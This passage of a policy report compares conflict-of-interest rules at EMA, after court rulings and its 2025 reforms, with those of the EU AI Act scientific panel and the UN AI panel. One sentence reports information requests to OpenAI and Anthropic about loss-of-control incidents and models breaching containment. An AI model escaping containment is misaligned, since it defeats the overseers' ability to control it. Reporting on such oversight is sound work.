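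- **EMA's policy.** EMA has broad discretion to balance impartiality against expertise. But it cannot apply its policy in a way that lets someone leading an industry-sponsored trial help assess a rival drug. A refusal could be worth a lot to the trial's sponsor.

The Court annulled the refusal. It also found that EMA should have consulted its standing advisory group on psychiatry, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024) explains. The annulment did not put Hopveus on the market, because the Court had not judged whether the drug worked.

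This ruling badly weakens all four agencies' 2012 defence that collective decisions protect them against one biased member. It also affects the rule in EMA's 2011 matrix that let the leader of a clinical trial join an advisory group's discussion without voting. The auditors had praised the matrix for its clarity, but clear criteria can still be too permissive.

The cases are a limited check on experts. Companies brought all three to overturn unfavourable decisions, and a company has no reason to sue over an expert who was biased in its favour, which is the kind of conflict that campaigners worry about most.

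### EMA's rules since May 2025

EMA revised its policy in December 2024 and gave the Pharma Mar and D & A Pharma rulings as the reason, in European Medicines Agency's *Revision of EMA Policy 0044* (2025). The new rules took effect in May 2025. This is how they compare with the 2011 rules for an ordinary committee member:

| Interest in a drug company | 2011 | Since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Works there now | Barred | Barred |
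| Left one year ago | Sits out discussion and vote on certain products | No part in work on any of the company's products |
| Left four years ago | Discusses certain products, does not vote | No restriction |
| Owns shares now | Barred | Barred |
| Leads a clinical trial now | Sits out discussion and vote on certain products | No part in work on that drug or others for the same condition |
| Institution has a grant for the member's work | No restriction | Cannot be rapporteur for the company's products |
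| Spouse owns shares | No restriction | No part in work on the company's products |

The new restrictions on former employees are broader but end sooner. Someone who worked only on a company's blood thinner must now stay out of work on its cancer drug too, but the restrictions end after three years instead of five. There is no cooling-off period for shares, so a member who sells them can work on the company's drugs straight away.

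EMA has partly closed the gap that the auditors criticised in its rules on research grants. A grant paid to an expert personally now counts as a financial interest and excludes them. If a company pays the grant to the expert's institution instead, the expert can still discuss the company's drugs and vote on them, but can no longer lead the assessment.

The European Medicines Agency's policy (2024) also follows the Pharma Mar ruling on hospitals and universities. A hospital or university unit that develops or manufactures medicines may count as a company, but the rest of the institution does not.

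EMA's staff decide how far each expert can take part, and they check declarations before and after the expert's involvement. They must also screen committee members before EMA formally accepts a nomination. In a case like that of the reappointed committee member, EMA would now send its findings to the appointing authority beforehand, but only "for their consideration". National authorities remain responsible for conflicts among their own staff and experts.

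Committee members must tell EMA as soon as they intend to take a job in industry, even if they have not signed a contract, and EMA then stops their involvement. The rule addresses the auditors' concern about people who negotiate a new job while still in their old role, but it does not stop anyone from taking the job.

### What the stricter rules cost and achieved

The agencies had warned in 2012 that strict rules would cost them expertise. Applied Clinical Trials reported that EMA's chief policy adviser, Noel Wathion, later defended a more flexible version of the agency's policy on the same grounds. After the 2025 changes, a European federation of allergy and airways patients' associations raised a similar concern. EFA (2025) warned that patient representatives risk exclusion from key discussions because they have advised companies on patients' needs. Few patients do this work, so losing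 even a handful could matter. EFA did not count actual exclusions.

It is harder to say whether stricter rules lead to better or different scientific opinions. The agencies did not base their reforms on evidence of either effect. EMA wanted to comply with the court rulings, and EFSA justified its cooling-off periods by citing the perception that industry might "capture" a regulator. These are reasonable grounds for a public body, but they don't establish whether the earlier opinions were wrong.

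The rulings do not settle this either. D & A Pharma tried to submit a doctoral thesis on whether the active ingredient of Hopveus works against alcohol dependence, but the Court refused to consider it. Aplidin may come closer to a test, because Pharma Mar announced in 2024 that EMA would evaluate the drug again. If EMA reached a different conclusion without the conflicted expert, that would be some evidence that the expert had influenced the first one. But the other experts might also have been replaced, and the result for one drug would be weak evidence about EMA's opinions in general.

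## How the rules of AI expert panels compare (2025 and 2026)

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The European Commission created a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce the Act, and announced its 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members serve renewable two-year terms and advise national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

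The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's two main powers. A simple majority, 31 of the 60 members, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk from a general-purpose model. If at least a third of the members (20) agree, the rapporteur for a task can ask the AI Office to demand information from a model's provider. The AI Office can close an alert without acting on it and turn down a request it finds unnecessary or disproportionate.

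The panel's advice already affects particular companies. In autumn 2026 it contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached its containment.

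The UN panel has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 for three years. It writes a yearly report summarising research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and has no power over companies or governments. Its founding text is the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325.

### The auditors' tests applied to both panels

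The 2012 audit is older than both panels, so applying its tests to them is an extrapolation that the auditors have not endorsed. This is how the founding documents compare on the main points:

| Policy for members | EU scientific panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of interests | With the application and after any change | With the nomination and afterwards |
| Public declarations | Yes | Not required |
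| Screening before appointment | Yes | No procedure stated |
| Assessment criteria | Only for jobs and contracts with AI providers | No |
| Public record of interests declared at meetings | Not required | Not required |
| Breach of trust procedure | Dismissal possible, no criteria | No |
| Gifts | No | No |
| Jobs after leaving | No | No |

The EU panel does well on the early steps. The Commission both screens and appoints the members, so it cannot overlook another body's warning, as happened with the EMA committee member in the audit. The AI Office also checks applications against public information such as publications, a type of search that EMA had thought not worth the cost. The Commission's web page on the panel has the members' biographies and downloadable declarations, so outsiders can compare the two. The auditors found jobs missing from an ECHA declaration by making the same comparison.

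The regulation gives little detail on which interests count, but the declaration form supplies most of what is missing. On the form, which comes with the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), experts declare jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and advisory board roles from the past five years, a longer period than the cooling-off periods EFSA and EMA now use. They also declare research support for themselves or their institutions, including "non-monetary support". Free computing credits from an AI company would presumably count, though the form does not name them. Other questions cover patents, expert testimony and the interests of spouses, children and parents.

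Applicants must declare ties to any organisation with an interest in the panel's field. This is the broad test that EFSA's critics wanted, at least for disclosure.

The form is more lenient about shares. Its question on them covers only current investments worth more than €10,000 in one company, or carrying at least 5% of the votes. Someone with €9,000 of shares in an AI developer could answer "no", although a final question covers anything else that might undermine independence. EMA and EFSA exclude experts who have a holding of that size in a relevant company.

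The rules are much vaguer about what the Commission does with the answers. Only a job or contract with an AI provider has a fixed consequence. The regulation bars employment or contracts "which could affect" an expert's independence, while the call bars them without that qualification. Neither covers contracts held by the expert's employer. For example, a testing organisation could earn much of its income from an AI company while one of its staff sits on the panel.

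For all other interests, Commission officials judge each case and can reject the candidate, exclude them from certain meetings or drafting work, or bar them from discussing and voting on particular items. The auditors criticised ECHA for this kind of discretion. The AI Act does require the AI Office to set up systems and procedures for managing conflicts of interest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. These could include detailed criteria, but an applicant could not tell from the regulation or the call whether they do.

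The panel's rules of procedure might settle some of this, since they must explain how the independence rules apply in practice. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish them, but the Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention them. The regulation itself requires the Commission to consider conflicts when it assigns a task, but does not require members to declare interests for each agenda item.

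The ban on working for a provider ends with the expert's term, so a member could join an AI company the day after leaving. Members must report "upcoming activities", though, which arguably includes a job they have agreed to take. If a member hides an interest, the AI Office can dismiss them. Unlike EFSA today, the AI Office has no published list of factors for choosing a penalty and no duty to review the work that member contributed to.

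Under the call's privacy statement, the AI Office keeps applicants' personal data only for the panel's term of office, which ends around mid-2028 for the first members. The auditors compared later declarations with earlier ones in 2012, but an auditor in 2030 might be unable to do the same with first-term declarations unless someone outside the Commission had saved the published copies.

None of these rules apply to the Commission's other advisers on AI. Four days after the panel's announcement, Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* on objections to one such adviser, Jim Hagemann Snabe. Snabe chairs the industrial company Siemens and was to advise the Commission on industrial uses of AI.

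### The October 2024 draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation for consultation in October 2024. The final text changed significantly on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency, according to *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2025) reports that the draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, and that the Commission narrowed this to independence from AI providers. As a result, the final text does not expressly treat work for copyright holders or think tanks as a problem.

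The LexisNexis summary is not fully reliable. It treats "GPAI" as the name of an international partnership, when here it means general-purpose AI. It also says the panel's choice of chair no longer needs the Commission's endorsement, but under the final regulation the Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation.

If the summary is right about conflicts, the draft was stricter in its wording. The practical difference may be smaller, because the Commission can still reject a candidate over any conflict it finds, even though it no longer has to.

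### A researcher with three ties

Suppose a researcher left an AI company 18 months ago, after working only on its main model. She still owns €40,000 of its shares, and a second AI company funds her university laboratory through a grant. EMA's 2011 matrix can be applied to her by reading "AI company" for "drug company" and "model" for "medicine":

| Her interest | Committee member under EMA's 2011 matrix | Member of the EU scientific panel |
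|---|---|---|
| Job that ended 18 months ago | Sits out discussion and vote on that model and its rivals | Declares it, and officials decide |
| €40,000 of shares | Barred | Declares them, and officials decide |
| Grant to her laboratory | No restriction | Declares it, and officials decide |

Under the matrix, her shares would bar her from serving as a member, though she could give evidence as an expert witness. If she sold them, her old job would still keep her out of discussions and votes on the company's model and its rivals for another six months. After that, she could join the discussions but not vote until five years after she left the job. The grant alone would not stop her from leading an assessment of the second company's model.

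Under the AI rules, the Commission could reject her, appoint her with restrictions or appoint her without restrictions. All three decisions would comply with the regulation, so two officials could treat identical applicants differently.

The grant could change this. If she had signed the grant agreement with the company herself, it would probably count as a contract with a provider and disqualify her. If her university had signed it, the ban would probably not apply. EMA's matrix was strict about shares and lax about grants. The AI panel's one firm rule does not cover shares, though it can apply to a grant.

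### Majority votes and teams of three

The majority requirement protects companies from a single hostile member, who would need 30 colleagues to agree before the panel could send an alert. It is much less effective against members who favour a company, because they only have to withhold their votes.

Recusals could make this worse. The regulation requires a majority of the panel's members, apparently including those who cannot vote. If ten members had to step aside because of ties to one company, an alert about its model would still need 31 votes from the remaining 50, or 62%. The companies with the most ties to panel members would then be the hardest to report. The panel may add more detailed procedures, but under the regulation it cannot lower the threshold below a simple majority.

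Much of the work also happens in small groups. For each task the Commission, after consulting the chair, may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. Only the rapporteur can ask a company for information on the panel's behalf. Twenty colleagues can authorise a request, but they cannot force the rapporteur to make one. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors can see what the company provides, so the other 57 members cannot check the rapporteur's account against the documents. If the AI Office acts on an alert, a team of three again advises on the measures.

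In 2012 the agencies argued that collective decisions dilute bias. That defence is therefore weaker here than it was for them, even apart from the Court of Justice's later ruling. The AI regulation does guard against one kind of overlap. If the Commission asks a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether this compromises the member's current panel task and, if so, reassign that task.

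### The UN panel's appointments and funding

Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, so the researcher with three ties would have to report all three. The resolution does not specify who examines the disclosures, what action follows or whether the public can see them. The United Nations' *FAQ* presents disclosure and service in a personal capacity as the safeguards for impartiality. It adds that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

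The appointments showed that disclosure does little to settle disputes over conflicts of interest. The General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Ukraine abstained because of what it called a potential conflict of interest. It said the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions and helped to run a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a country could not oppose one candidate and support the rest. The EU's ban would have excluded this expert only if the bank counted as an AI provider.

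The UN panel also has closer industry ties than the EU panel. Four of its 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The EU rules would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI systems or models. Oweke, who represented a group of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says the resolution lacks detail because governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they left the panel's leaders to write the rules of procedure.

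The panel's preliminary report in July 2026 drew more criticism. It named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that it gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations from individual members. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture, and asked for published declarations and a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

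Tucker and colleagues also complained that the report warns about AI developers testing their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from those developers. The four EU agencies had a similar problem with industry studies in 2012, and stricter rules for members would not have solved it.

In September the dispute turned to the donors. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after an investigation into the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties belong partly to the organisation, so they could exist even if no member declared any interests. The resolution invites contributions from states, private companies and foundations, and its only safeguard is that the contributions be public.

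### How scarce independent experts are

The agencies argued in 2012 that they would lose expertise under strict rules. The argument may be stronger for AI, since Oweke describes AI research as heavily funded by industry. A ban on company grants could therefore exclude many academics who have never worked for a company.

A ban on current jobs and contracts does not seem to make a panel too hard to fill, though. The Commission filled all 60 seats and found at least one expert from every EU country. Most of them work in academia, and the rest in civil society, independent research or organisations linked to the public sector. The Commission also says the panel has experience of industry, so the ban did not exclude everyone with that background. This does not show that a panel would be as easy to fill under a long cooling-off period or a ban on grants.

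The UN received over 2,600 applications for 40 seats, or about 65 for each. It evidently appointed four people from large technology companies for reasons other than a shortage of applicants, although the total doesn't show how many applicants were qualified. Unlike EFSA's figures in 2012, neither panel's figures show how many strong candidates screening for conflicts might remove.

Experts may be even scarcer at the very top of the field. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. According to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), he also chaired a report for the British government and leads a project funded by a programme whose advisory board he joined. Kahl accepts that each role can be properly governed, but asks who checks how they fit together. Public appointments are not private interests in the usual sense, but overlapping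 functions decided the Court of Justice's 2019 ruling on an EMA rapporteur, so Kahl's question is fair for any expert with several roles.

Panels can limit the role of experts with industry ties without banning them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed admitting at most three such experts to each working group. This would keep some inside knowledge, but the cap does little if one of the three writes the draft. Panels would avoid that problem by using these experts as witnesses instead of members.

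### Where the comparison with the agencies is weak

EMA judges one medicine at a time, and a favourable opinion is worth money to one company. The AI panels spend much of their time on broader questions, such as how to test models or which risks deserve attention. An expert's advice on testing methods might help a former employer, but it would also affect every other developer, and the gain would be hard to measure.

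The closest case in the audit for this kind of work is EFSA's group on toxin thresholds. Most of its members had promoted the concept before they assessed it. Tucker and colleagues make a similar point about the UN report. They say its emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some prominent panel members.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, treats this as bias, not as a conflict of interest. Under its policy (IPCC, 2024), a conflict exists only if someone could gain directly and materially from the outcome. The policy also excludes past interests that can no longer reasonably affect behaviour, so the researcher's shares would matter much more than her old job. The panel deals with bias by selecting people with a balance of views. This seems a sensible way to handle scientific opinions, but it depends on those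 selecting members recognising which views need a counterweight.

AI also differs from medicine in having few leading developers. EMA can bar a cardiologist from assessing one blood thinner and its rivals and still use her for hundreds of other medicines. General-purpose models nearly all compete with each other, so the same rule would exclude the researcher from most of the panel's work on individual models. If the rule covered only her former employer, she could help assess its main competitors, whose setbacks might raise the value of her shares. Restricting experts by product therefore works poorly for AI, which is a reason to deal with their shareholdings before appointing them.

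The two panels also differ in whether a member's conflict of interest could lead to a court challenge. If the Commission took a measure against an AI company on the advice of a conflicted expert, the company could ask the EU's courts to annul the measure, and the rulings on EMA's experts would give the company a plausible argument. The UN panel's reports are not binding, so there is no decision to annul. Outside scrutiny is the main check on that panel, and it is hard to scrutinise members' interests without seeing their declarations.
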